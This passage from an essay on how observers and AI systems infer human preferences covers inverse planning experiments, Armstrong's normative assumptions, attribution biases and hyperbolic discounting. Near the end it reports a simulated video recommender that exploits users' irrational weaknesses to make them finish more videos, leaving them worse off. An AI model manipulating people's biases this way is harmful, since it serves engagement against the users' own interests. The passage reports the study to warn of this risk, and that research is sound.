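The third experiment is the best evidence, because the participants had to carry a goal over to a situation they hadn't seen. Economists used car owners' preferences in the same way to predict the effect of a tax cut in Denmark. But the model with changing goals fitted the first two tasks best and the model with stops on the way fitted the third best, so the results support a family of models rather than a single one. Anyone applying that family elsewhere has to decide which kinds of goal to include.

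*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to goals that concern other agents. An onlooker watches a scene with several agents and has to work out whether one is helping or hindering another that is trying to climb a hill or open a box.

### Adding beliefs

Unlike the dots in the mazes, people often can't see everything, and then their actions depend on what they believe as well as what they want. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student on a campus where three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) compete for two parking spots. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the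 far spot, turns back and buys Korean food.

Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, and stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese food best. The long walk makes sense only if he thought the Mexican truck might be there. Participants therefore had to infer his favourite food and his false belief together, from the same walk.

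The model is a Bayesian theory of mind, which extends inverse planning to what the actor sees and believes. For a single action A, the formula is

$$P(B, D, V, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D) \times P(B_1 \mid V, B_0) \times P(V \mid S) \times P(B_0, D, S)$$

Here D is what the actor desires, S is the situation, and V is what the actor sees in it. B stands for the actor's beliefs, with B₀ before looking and B₁ after. The last factor contains the observer's prior assumptions about all of this. The other factors describe what someone in that position would see, how seeing it would change their beliefs, and what they would then do. The model again uses noisy rationality to describe how the actor chooses what to do, with a small penalty for every step the actor walks.

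An observer who needs to know only the beliefs and desires can add up the probabilities over everything else. Observers can also use the formula to learn about the world. For example, someone who can't see behind the building but watches the student walk around it and not come back can conclude that there is a truck there and that he prefers it to the Korean one.

Baker and colleagues showed sixteen people 73 scenes of this kind and asked what the actor wanted and what he had initially believed. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only an actor's path through a building with three food carts and had to work out which cart stood where. The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each had a part missing and with a rule based on the direction of movement. These are the correlations with people's average judgments:

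| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rule based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

With the cost of walking removed, the model could barely account for people's judgments about beliefs. This makes sense, because a detour is evidence that someone hopes to find something only if that person would rather avoid extra walking. The rule based on movement matched the belief judgments as well as the full model did, but it had ten adjustable weights in the first experiment and needed 48 in the second.

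The scores for desires are less impressive than they look, because the model in effect got seven situations right rather than 73. Each of the 73 scenes belonged to one of seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "looks behind the building and comes back". People's judgments of desires hardly varied within a type, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had no detectable relation to those judgments.

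The researchers generated 78 scenes but analysed only 73, because the actor's behaviour in the other five didn't fit the assumption of rationality. Excluding those scenes was reasonable in a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but it means the experiment provides no evidence about how people interpret someone like the smoker. Separate models exist for judging actors with known biases.

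### Sweets and electric shocks

The older psychological theories of how people infer preferences consist of rules about visible features of a choice and don't involve planning. One well-known rule is that a choice is more revealing if the chosen option has something the alternatives lack. Jern and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who orders the only boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich, which suggests that she likes aubergine. But if hers is also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie. Feature rules handle both cases but don't determine what to conclude when two rules conflict.

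Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a person's choice among bags of sweets. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet, X. They ranked highest a person who took a single X and left a bag of four other sweets. A person who took X along with three other sweets, and left a bag containing only one, ranked much lower, since nearly anyone would do that. About half of the students saw sets of electric shocks instead of sweets, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

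The model worked backward from choices to preferences, assuming that people are more likely to choose options they value more and that a bag's value is the sum of the values of its contents. Although the model was not fitted to the students' answers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with their average ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

They also tested two shortcuts that each use only part of Bayes' rule. The first ranks choices by how probable they would be if X were the person's favourite. For sweets, its ranking had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' ranking. It fails because someone offered only one bag is certain to take it, so choices that reveal nothing get the highest score. The second ranks choices by how surprising they are overall. It did better, with a correlation of 0.74, but it also gives a high score to a choice among four bags that all contain X, which reveals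 nothing about X.

Jern and colleagues built the competing feature-based model from ten features, such as how many sweets the person had turned down, and used part of the data to work out how much each should count. On choices held back for testing, this model averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, while the inverse decision-making model averaged 0.98 and 0.90. A version of the feature-based model designed not to overfit reached 0.85 and 0.88, so the inverse decision-making model had a clear advantage over it for sweets and almost none for shocks.

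Individual students differed more than these averages suggest. For 21 of the 39 students analyzed in the shock group, a single well-chosen feature fit better than the inverse model, but it was not the same feature for all of them. For 13 of the 41 students in the sweets group, even all ten features together fit no better than the inverse model.

A second experiment revisited a case in which two feature rules conflict. Lee chooses a bag containing sweets X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, and Rachel chooses X alone over two other single sweets. One rule suggests that Lee likes X more because he turned down more sweets, while the other suggests that Rachel does because she took nothing except X. The inverse model slightly favours Rachel, because even if Lee loved X, he could easily have liked another pair better. The participants also slightly favoured Rachel, as people had in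 Darren Newtson's original 1974 study, but Newtson's rules could not explain why.

The third experiment is evidence that people expect noisy rationality from others. Its thirty participants judged that repeated choices were stronger evidence of a preference, whereas repetition would have added nothing if they had expected people to choose perfectly. The observer in the smoker example grew more certain each day through the same inference, although it does no harm with sweets.

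The experiments give less support to the exact formula. When Jern and colleagues replaced the exponential with a simple proportional rule, the correlation for sweets dropped only from 0.98 to 0.96. They also acknowledge that their model, like the formula, handles near-identical options poorly. It infers a stronger liking for driving from a commuter who passes up a red bus and a blue bus than from one who passes up a single bus.

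### Do minds carry out this calculation?

A Bayesian model can closely match people's average judgments even if nobody performs the calculation. Suppose a hundred people watch the actor fetch the orange, and 88 are certain the actor prefers oranges while 12 are certain of the opposite. Their average confidence that the actor prefers oranges is 0.88, the same as Bayes' rule gives, but nobody has weighed any probabilities. The ratings in the mazes and the food-truck scenes are also averages across people, so the analysis of individual students by Jern and colleagues is valuable, even though its results are mixed.

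Most of these researchers make a weaker claim. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish the problem a mind solves from the procedure it uses to solve it, and they offer inverse planning as an account of the problem. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, suggest that the two approaches might both be right, with people using rules about features to quickly approximate the answer that inverting a choice model would give. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any shortcut that gives approximately the right answers is compatible with it. The theory can be refuted mainly where a shortcut and the full calculation disagree. They disagreed in the films in which the dot had passed up a gap, and people's judgments there matched the full calculation.

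People can't be doing the full calculation in complicated situations, because it takes too long. Three food carts in three places, two of which may be closed, make 24 possible worlds, and the model needs a plan for each one. Ten carts in ten places can be arranged in over 3.6 million ways, even without counting which carts are open. Baker and colleagues note that optimal planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, though good approximations exist for some problems with millions of states. They suggest that people might alternate between beliefs and desires, guessing the actor's beliefs, using them to infer desires, and then using the desires to improve the guess about beliefs.

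People may instead have learned to recognise what others want, much as they recognise faces. Baker and colleagues allow that this could supplement the Bayesian model, with a neural network quickly approximating the model's answers. A stronger version of the idea drops the Bayesian model altogether. *Machine Theory of Mind*, by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), describes a network with no built-in formula for planning that learned to predict the behaviour of simulated agents in small grid worlds by watching many of them.

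The experiments described here don't rule this out. They count against simple rules with a handful of cues, which needed new weights for each task. A network with enough varied experience might handle a new wall or an unfamiliar set of food carts without explicitly comparing costs and rewards. The infant results are some evidence against this, since infants have had so little experience, but ten months of watching people still provides a lot of data.

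In all of the adult experiments, the researchers supplied the possible explanations. Participants knew that the dot was heading for A, B or C, or that the student wanted one of three kinds of food. Choosing among three explanations is much easier than thinking of them, which the smoker's friends have to do for themselves. To account for how people think of explanations, the theory has only a prior over desires, which the modeller has to write.

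The assumption that people act rationally may also hold in fewer situations than people think. Baker and colleagues point out that walking towards food is an ancient task that humans probably plan well, so onlookers who assume good planning will usually be right. They suggest that people may extend the same assumption to situations where others plan badly, which would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising. An AI system that made the same assumption would be good at predicting what people want for lunch, but it could wrongly conclude that someone who smokes every day is content to smoke.

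## Whether human agreement about motives can supply the missing assumption

Most people who saw the smoker swear while lighting up would say that the smoker wants to quit. Stuart Armstrong proposes giving an AI system whatever lets them agree. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he lists judgments that almost everyone accepts, usually including the person they are about. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The judgment about drunkenness is especially useful for preference learning because it concerns the planner. An observer can use it to identify actions that are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

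Behaviour alone cannot justify judgments about motives, so people who agree on those judgments must share normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann inferred. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people inheriting much the same mental machinery for judging others, and to each person judging others with the machinery they use on themselves. An AI system could therefore adopt a single normative assumption, that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person's actual preferences and rationality.

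Calling human judgments "informative" is a modest claim, since it lets the system treat them as evidence without taking any of them as final. But the idea that an AI system should use these assumptions because people share them is itself a normative assumption, and Armstrong presents it as one.

### The same prices, a bias or a taste

In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, as in the experiment with social security numbers. *Anchoring vs taste* compares this with a liking for nuts. An actor called H watches one of two film scenes, then says what it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one scene, someone wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel, which lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, someone eats the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. H offers £1 after the low number or the bar without nuts, and £3 after the high number or the bar with nuts.

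The prices don't distinguish the two cases, so Armstrong looks inside H. One part, the modeller, picks out the considerations that matter and sends them to another part, the assessor, which returns a price. The assessor also receives the film directly, so the wheel can affect the price even if the modeller leaves it out. This happens in H, whose modeller includes the nuts but not the wheel's number. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that whatever the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to the actor's reward function. So for H, anchoring is a bias and the liking for nuts is a preference.

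Another actor, H′, offers the same prices, while its modeller passes on information about the number but not the nuts. By the same rule, H′ genuinely prefers chocolate that somebody has linked to a high number, and has an irrational weakness for nuts.

Armstrong agrees that H′ is ridiculous, but only if we think of it as a human. The rule about the modeller applies equally to both actors, so it can't be what makes H′ seem absurd. The reader adds an assumption about the sort of thing people care about.

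The rule can also conflict with how most people would judge real cases. Someone may be happier in a sunlit kitchen without ever noticing why. The rule would treat the effect of sunlight as a bias, but most people would call it a preference.

### Preferences as a stance

If an observer can dismiss H′ only by thinking of it as a human, it is unclear what fact about H′ the observer has found. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong answers that there is no such fact, and that saying someone has certain preferences means interpreting them in a certain way for some purpose.

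Armstrong contrasts his *preference stance* with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance works well for predicting the outcome when the program AlphaZero plays Go, but physics works better for predicting the path of a planet. The preference stance allows the agent to be irrational, and its purpose is to satisfy the agent rather than predict what it will do.

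People easily adopt one version of the preference stance, in which they treat something as another human. When they applied it to the weather, they came to believe in gods. "Thor is angry" is a more complex theory than electromagnetism, but it feels simpler to people because they already have the machinery for recognising anger. An AI system without that machinery could have all the world's video feeds, predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view that conclusion would not be wrong.

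The same argument might also rule out computer files. Someone who simulated a computer particle by particle could predict everything it did without mentioning files, but computers do have files. Perhaps preferences are real in the same way, as part of a useful higher-level description. The comparison is good, but people agree on how to check what files a computer has, roughly by looking at what the file viewer displays, and they don't agree on how to check what the smoker wants.

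The practical proposal doesn't depend on the stance, though. A comment under another of Armstrong's essays, *Normative assumptions*, points out that he seems to assume moral anti-realism, and that a realist could make the same case. The realist would say that there is a fact about what the smoker wants and that human judgments are our best evidence of it. The two views differ on whether everyone could be wrong about the smoker. A realist would accept that they could, but on Armstrong's view there is no independent fact to be wrong about, so they could be wrong only if their judgment clashed with other judgments they accept.

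### Regret, answers and stories

*Normative assumptions* proposes regret, in the everyday sense, as a signal of what people want. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says "I'm happy with my gift" after the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after the iPhone. Let α be how much more they value the sword than the iPhone. Let s be how much they value *saying* they are happy, rather than unhappy, after receiving the sword, and let i be the same for the iPhone. Armstrong considers only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational, and the behaviour implies:

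$$\text{rational: } s \geq 0 \geq i \qquad\qquad \text{anti-rational: } s \leq 0 \leq i$$

It gives no information about α, because the person didn't choose the gift. If we assume expressions of regret are accurate, α cannot be negative, so the person likes the sword at least as much as the iPhone.

The person could still be an anti-rational planner who wants the sword, also wants to lie about wanting it, and botches the lie. Watching what the person does to get the sword would help, since someone who tries to get it and then says they are pleased looks rational. The anti-rational reading would then require the person to be competent at getting swords but incompetent at lying about them. Such mixed planners are more complex, so a preference for simple explanations now counts against them, but only because the assumption about regret has already fixed what the person wants.

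However, people don't always mean what they say about presents. They may be talking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the iPhone. Listing such exceptions makes the assumption much less simple. A commenter adds the case of a person who regrets every choice, so that their regret is no evidence of their preferences. A system that relied on regret alone might also try to minimise regret, which would be a strange way to treat someone.

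A more general approach is to ask people what they value, which Armstrong discusses in a companion essay, also called *Normative assumptions*. But people lie, mislead, and hold biased opinions of themselves. Developers could train a system to discount false statements, but they would need a database of labelled falsehoods, and the labels would themselves be human statements. If speakers label their own statements, someone who wrongly claims "I am not racist" may also label that claim true. If other people do the labelling, their biases determine whose statements the system discounts.

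Armstrong therefore looks at how people decide that a reason is irrelevant. He imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment in which the price changes by the same amount. In the first, a random number changes the price in a quiet classroom. In the second, a vendor in a shop changes it by insulting or complimenting the buyer. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast to the world. He would call the effect a bias in the classroom, perfectly rational in the broadcast, and somewhere in between in the shop. People tell stories about themselves that contain a few large emotions, such as shame and joy, and they treat small isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions. No large emotion is at stake in the classroom, so the change in price looks like an error.

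On this account, the smoker's friends will probably call the smoking a compulsion unless it belongs to some larger story, such as being the kind of person who doesn't take orders from doctors. Armstrong suggests teaching an AI system to recognise the main emotions and stories before letting it interpret what people say. He concedes that this method still consists of humans answering questions, and that other people and cultures would tell different stories.

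### How far people agree

Armstrong picked the angry man and the drunk because hardly anyone disputes them. In *Three anchorings* he admits that agreement comes in degrees. He hasn't run the experiment, but he expects nearly everyone to call it a bias when a random number raises the price of chocolate, and a preference when better-tasting chocolate sells for more. He expects disagreement about buyers who pay less because the vendor is rude.

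Evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann cite against a simple account of rationality also bears on this premise. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one. Other work found that changing only the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values.

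Culture also affects how people explain behaviour. In 1984, Joan Miller found that when Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour, Americans typically referred to the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. She attributed this to different cultural conceptions of the person, not to differences in knowledge or reasoning ability. If she was right, more information would not necessarily make the two groups agree. *Attribution Theory*, a later summary by Simply Psychology, says that the tendency to explain behaviour by character is strongest in individualistic societies and weakens or reverses in collectivistic ones.

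Miller's result doesn't refute Armstrong, who expects agreement to vary between cultures. Two people can explain an outburst differently and still agree that the man was angry. But the difference in explanation could affect what an assistant does for the smoker. If the assistant attributes the smoking to weak will, it might suggest a course in self-control, but if it attributes the smoking to an office where everyone smokes, it might suggest a different place to have coffee.

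### Agreeing and being wrong

Even if everyone agreed about a person's motives, they could still be wrong. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The students tended to think that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew that the writers had not chosen their side. Course materials from Lumen Learning describe a similar mistake about a quiz. Joe wrote the hardest questions he could from his own obscure knowledge, and Stan could answer only one of five. Students who watched rated Joe as significantly more intelligent, although only Joe had been able to choose questions that suited his knowledge. An AI system that learned from these onlookers would learn their mistake, and their agreement would make it more confident in that mistake.

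Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*, which means giving too much weight to character and too little to the situation. Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error* reports that people make it more often about strangers than about people they know well. So the smoker's friends are better judges than passers-by, and an AI system that collected judgments from many strangers would rely on the worse judges.

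A related claim is that people explain their own behaviour by the situation but other people's by character. This would be a problem for Armstrong, who expects people's judgments of themselves to match what others think of them. But when Bertram Malle combined the available studies in 2006, the average difference fell to zero after he corrected for possible publication bias. For decades, textbooks had relied on a handful of positive studies and ignored many that found nothing. Malle did find the difference for negative events, and the reverse for positive ones. Preference learning depends heavily on negative events, because observers most need to separate what someone wants from what they do when that person has a lapse.

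The *bias blind spot*, which Emily Pronin and colleagues described, causes a similar problem. People readily see biases in others but deny their own. The smoker's friends may all see an addiction where the smoker sees a free choice, so the two sources that Armstrong hopes will confirm each other can conflict over the actions an AI system needs to classify. Some evidence also suggests that observers infer too much from a few actions. According to *Perceptions of Behavioral Consistency*, people rate their own behaviour as more variable than observers do, and only the people themselves are aware of the gap.

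People also tend to assume that others share their attitudes, a bias called *false consensus*. This assumption can sometimes help them guess what others want. In a 1987 study of married couples by Stephen Hoch, the spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own. An AI system without tastes like the smoker's can't guess this way.

### Imagining and asking

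*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) used 25 experiments to test the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Most of the experiments compared people who had received this advice with people who had not.

Even without the advice, accuracy depended a lot on what people had to judge. Most groups correctly named the emotion in 18 to 20 of 24 posed faces showing happiness, sadness, anger or fear, where guessing would get about 6. They correctly judged 12 to 14 of 20 videos of genuine and fake smiles, where guessing would get 10. On ten videos in which half the speakers were lying, they averaged 4.9 correct, about what guessing would get. Armstrong's red-faced man is therefore an easy case. People are much worse at judging whether a statement is sincere, which they would have to do before using it as evidence of what someone wants.

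Advice to take the other person's perspective did not improve accuracy, although roughly two thirds of people in a preliminary survey expected it to. In the first fifteen experiments, which used faces, postures, smiles and lies, people who took the other person's perspective did slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In nine more, participants mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of their romantic partners or of strangers they had just met. There, the advice made one measure of accuracy slightly worse and had no reliable effect on two others.

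Knowing the other person helped only a little. In one of these experiments, participants predicted how someone would rate 21 opinions on a seven-point scale. Without the advice, they matched their partner's exact answer 4.6 times on average and a stranger's 3.4 times. Random answers would match 3 times on average. Whenever Eyal and colleagues measured confidence in these predictions of tastes and opinions, participants greatly overestimated their accuracy.

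In the final experiment, people who talked to the other person became more accurate, while those who only imagined that person's perspective did not. *Through a looking glass darkly* likewise calls getting someone's perspective directly the most widely effective method, and says people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method.

This is a good argument for building AI systems that ask. But in the experiments on preferences, a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the other person said they preferred, so it is not surprising that talking to them helped. If the smoker says "I want to quit", a friend who has asked will correctly predict that answer. Whether to trust what the smoker says over what the smoker does is still a normative question.

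### When agreement is enough

Armstrong can reply that the studies of error don't threaten his proposal, because the people in them were judging facts that didn't depend on their judgments, such as Joe's intelligence or a spouse's rating of bowling. If the smoker's preference is partly a matter of interpretation, people who know all the facts and agree that the smoker wants to quit aren't making the kind of mistake that Joe's audience made.

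This reply works only for the part of a judgment that people would keep once they knew the facts. Someone who thinks the smoker enjoys smoking may not know about the packets in the bin. An AI system would therefore need to correct people's factual errors before relying on their agreement. In cases like the rude vendor, it would find no agreement to rely on.

Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a plan in which people build the right assumptions into the AI system and it does most of the inferring. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, write that a complete list of assumptions would be "prohibitively complex" to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some, see what the system does and refine them. The system might instead learn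 to judge motives from labelled behaviour, just as networks learned to recognise cats from labelled pictures even though people can't easily explain how they recognise one. It would then reproduce people's judgments, including their disagreements.

A system that learned to tell preferences from errors would also know how to exploit the errors, so its knowledge would be as useful to a cigarette company as to a smoker. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender whose only goal was to get users to watch each video to the end. Five features of every video appealed to the user's preferences, and five to irrational weaknesses, such as susceptibility to cliffhangers. A recommender that knew both sets got users to finish 77 per cent of its videos, while one that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish 46 per cent. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something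 else, the first recommender was worth about −2.4 to users and the second about +3. These numbers depend on how the simulation weighted the two kinds of feature.

### Situations nobody has judged

Starting with familiar cases is reasonable, since an assistant that agreed with sensible people about drunkenness, anger and regret would already avoid many bad mistakes. Armstrong worries about what happens afterwards, because he thinks human judgments of motive work well only in typical situations. He counts the world of *Star Trek* as typical because its aliens are slight variants of modern humans. People who can rewrite their own minds, or who have merged with AI systems, would not be typical.

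Suppose an AI system could offer the smoker a treatment that changes what they enjoy, so that they would no longer want cigarettes, coffee, or the company of the friends they smoke with. Some people would say the treatment grants the smoker's wish to quit, and others would say it replaces the person who had that wish. Two AI systems could match human judgments about every smoker who has ever lived and still disagree about whether to offer the treatment, and the judgments they learned from would not settle which system was right.

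## Building known biases into preference inference

To allow for a smoker who wants to quit but keeps giving in, an observer needs a formula for how such a person plans. Evans and colleagues used hyperbolic discounting, a formula from psychology, in their model of the person's planning, which also included false beliefs.

To *discount* a reward is to count it for less because it comes later. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward worth U that is d steps away counts for

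$$\frac{U}{1 + kd}$$

where k sets how much delay matters. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so people who discount this way change their minds. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone takes 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow, which count for only 55. The same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), but when the thirtieth day comes, they take the 100 dollars.

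### A donut on the way to the café

Suppose an actor with k = 1 is looking for lunch. A meal at the café is worth 10 to them and a donut is worth 6, and the donut shop is on the way to the café.

| Where the actor is | Donut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donut shop and 4 from the café | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| One step before the donut shop | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.3 |
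| At the donut shop | 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

The actor sets off for the café and still wants to go there one step before reaching the donut shop, but then stops at the donut shop's door. If this happens every day, an observer who counts visits will conclude that the actor prefers donuts.

*Exponential discounting*, which most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes, can't produce this pattern. It multiplies a reward by a fixed factor γ for every step of delay. At the start the actor compares 6γ³ with 10γ⁴, and at the donut shop 6 with 10γ. Both comparisons favour the café if γ is above 0.6 and the donut if it is below. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

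A hyperbolic discounter's behavior also depends on whether they foresee the reversal. A *naive* actor assumes their preferences will stay the same, so they take the route past the donut shop and give in. A *sophisticated* actor predicts their own future choices correctly. If a back street leads to the café in 5 steps without passing the donut shop, the meal's discounted value by that route is 10/6 = 1.67. This is more than the donut's 1.5, so the sophisticated actor takes the back street. If the back street took 6 steps, the meal's value would be only 1.43, and the sophisticated actor would head for the donut from the start.

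### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

The observer that Evans and colleagues built doesn't know in advance which kind of actor it is watching. It considers many combinations of five things: how much each restaurant is worth to the actor (U), what the actor believes about which restaurants are open (b), the discount rate k, the actor's type Y (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), and the noise parameter β. Bayes' rule then gives

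$$P(U, b, k, Y, \beta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid U, b, k, Y, \beta) \times P(U, b, k, Y, \beta)$$

The last factor is the prior, which Evans and colleagues spread evenly over a limited range of values. They wrote the planner as a short computer program that general-purpose software can invert, so adding another bias requires changing the program but no new mathematics.

Their examples use a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice walks towards the café but turns in at the donut branch next to it. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was slightly nearer. So either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, but not too much more. With the distances in the example above, k = 1 and a donut worth 6, she heads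 for the café only if it is worth more than 7.5 and gives in only if it is worth less than 12.

Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the nearby donut branch, as a sophisticated actor would. But her route also goes by the noodle shop, which is closed. If she didn't know it was closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The observer keeps both explanations and gives the noodle shop a high value only in the one where Beth thought it was open.

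The model also gives each restaurant an immediate reward and a delayed one, which the actor receives a step later. A donut can then be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards, as a cigarette may be for the smoker.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here. Evans and colleagues put the factor 1/(1 + kd) into the planner, which treats impatience as an error and the undiscounted values as what the actor really wants. Someone else could put the same factor into the reward function and conclude that Alice simply values having things now. Both models predict the same walk, so treating impatience as an error is a normative assumption, though many people who have regretted giving in to temptation would accept it.

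### Whether people explain choices this way

Evans and colleagues tested their model against people's judgments. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the actor knew which restaurants were open, and saw two earlier trips that suggested the actor liked the café. They then saw a walk like Alice's or Beth's and rated four explanations of it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting a change.

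In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words and without having seen any earlier trips or knowing what the actor knew. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Some thought, for example, that the actor hadn't known about the nearer donut branch, or liked the second one better. The model also ranked these explanations higher, because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, such as 7.5 to 12.

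The third experiment asked 50 people directly about an actor's preferences. They saw the actor go to the donut store twice and to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the actor preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants chose the café. A version of the model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts.

Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agreed with the model, but they report a 95 per cent interval of 7 points either way, which includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, that interval is too narrow, because 7 points would be one standard error and the 95 per cent interval would run from about 40 to 68 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people tend to choose the café, though it does suggest that many of them weren't just counting visits, since otherwise most would have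 chosen the donut store.

All three experiments measure agreement with onlookers, who could be wrong about Alice. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work.

### When the observer knows the bias exactly

Suppose the observer already knew that an actor was naive and discounted hyperbolically with k = 1. Skalse and Abate prove that even then, unlimited observation may not show which policy would be best for the actor. One of their examples concerns a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, the benefits that follow have a reward of 30, and going home has a reward of 0. At the start, the whole plan is worth

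$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

so joining looks worthwhile. Once the actor has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. A naive actor therefore buys a membership and doesn't use it. A sophisticated actor foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* actor, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

The naive actor wants to be fit and keeps giving in. But someone with very different rewards would behave in exactly the same way:

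| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, seen from the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise (13) | Buy and go home (1) |

If both people are noisily rational about these values, they also make mistakes equally often, so we can't tell them apart by their mistakes. A friend should push the first person to go to the gym and leave the second alone.

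The problem in the gym example is a general one. Skalse and Abate show that in nearly every environment where each episode eventually ends, any reward function has a rival that leads to the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds unless the two kinds of discounting agree about the first step of delay. They prove only that a rival exists; it may be an odd one, and the two best policies may differ only in some minor respect. A prior that few people care about gym membership for its own sake would settle the gym case well enough, but the observer could not have learned that prior from this actor's behaviour.

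### When the observer has the wrong bias

In practice, the observer's model of the planner will also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong it can be before the observer infers a reward function with the wrong best policy. An observer that assumes perfect planning is guaranteed to get the right best policy only if the actor does plan perfectly. An observer that assumes noisy rationality will still get it right as long as the actor, in every situation, chooses the best action more often than any other. If the observer needs to rank *all* policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β. The smoker doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because on most days the smoker chooses the worse action.

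None of the standard models works with a wrong discount rate, even when discounting is exponential. An actor with γ = 0.5 takes a donut worth 6 now over a meal worth 10 one step later, because the meal counts for only 5. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 will conclude that the meal is worth less than 6.7. The models also all fail when the observer is wrong about what each action leads to. These results require exactly the right best policy, though, and Skalse and Abate expect that an almost correct rate would give an almost correct policy. But their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reports that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

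Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a similar warning. For any set of observed actions from a continuous range, they can construct an actor who differs very little from the observer's model but whose rewards the observer will get badly wrong. This actor is biased in exactly the actions the observer happened to see, and real people's biases don't work that way.

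They therefore add a condition that many ordinary biases meet. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under that condition,

$$\text{expected error in the reward} \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model of the actor}$$

The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. The error in the model of the actor is how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the actor encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards. A more accurate model of the actor guarantees a smaller maximum error in the reward.

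Hong and colleagues checked this in simulations and with ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect flying towards the way people really flew.

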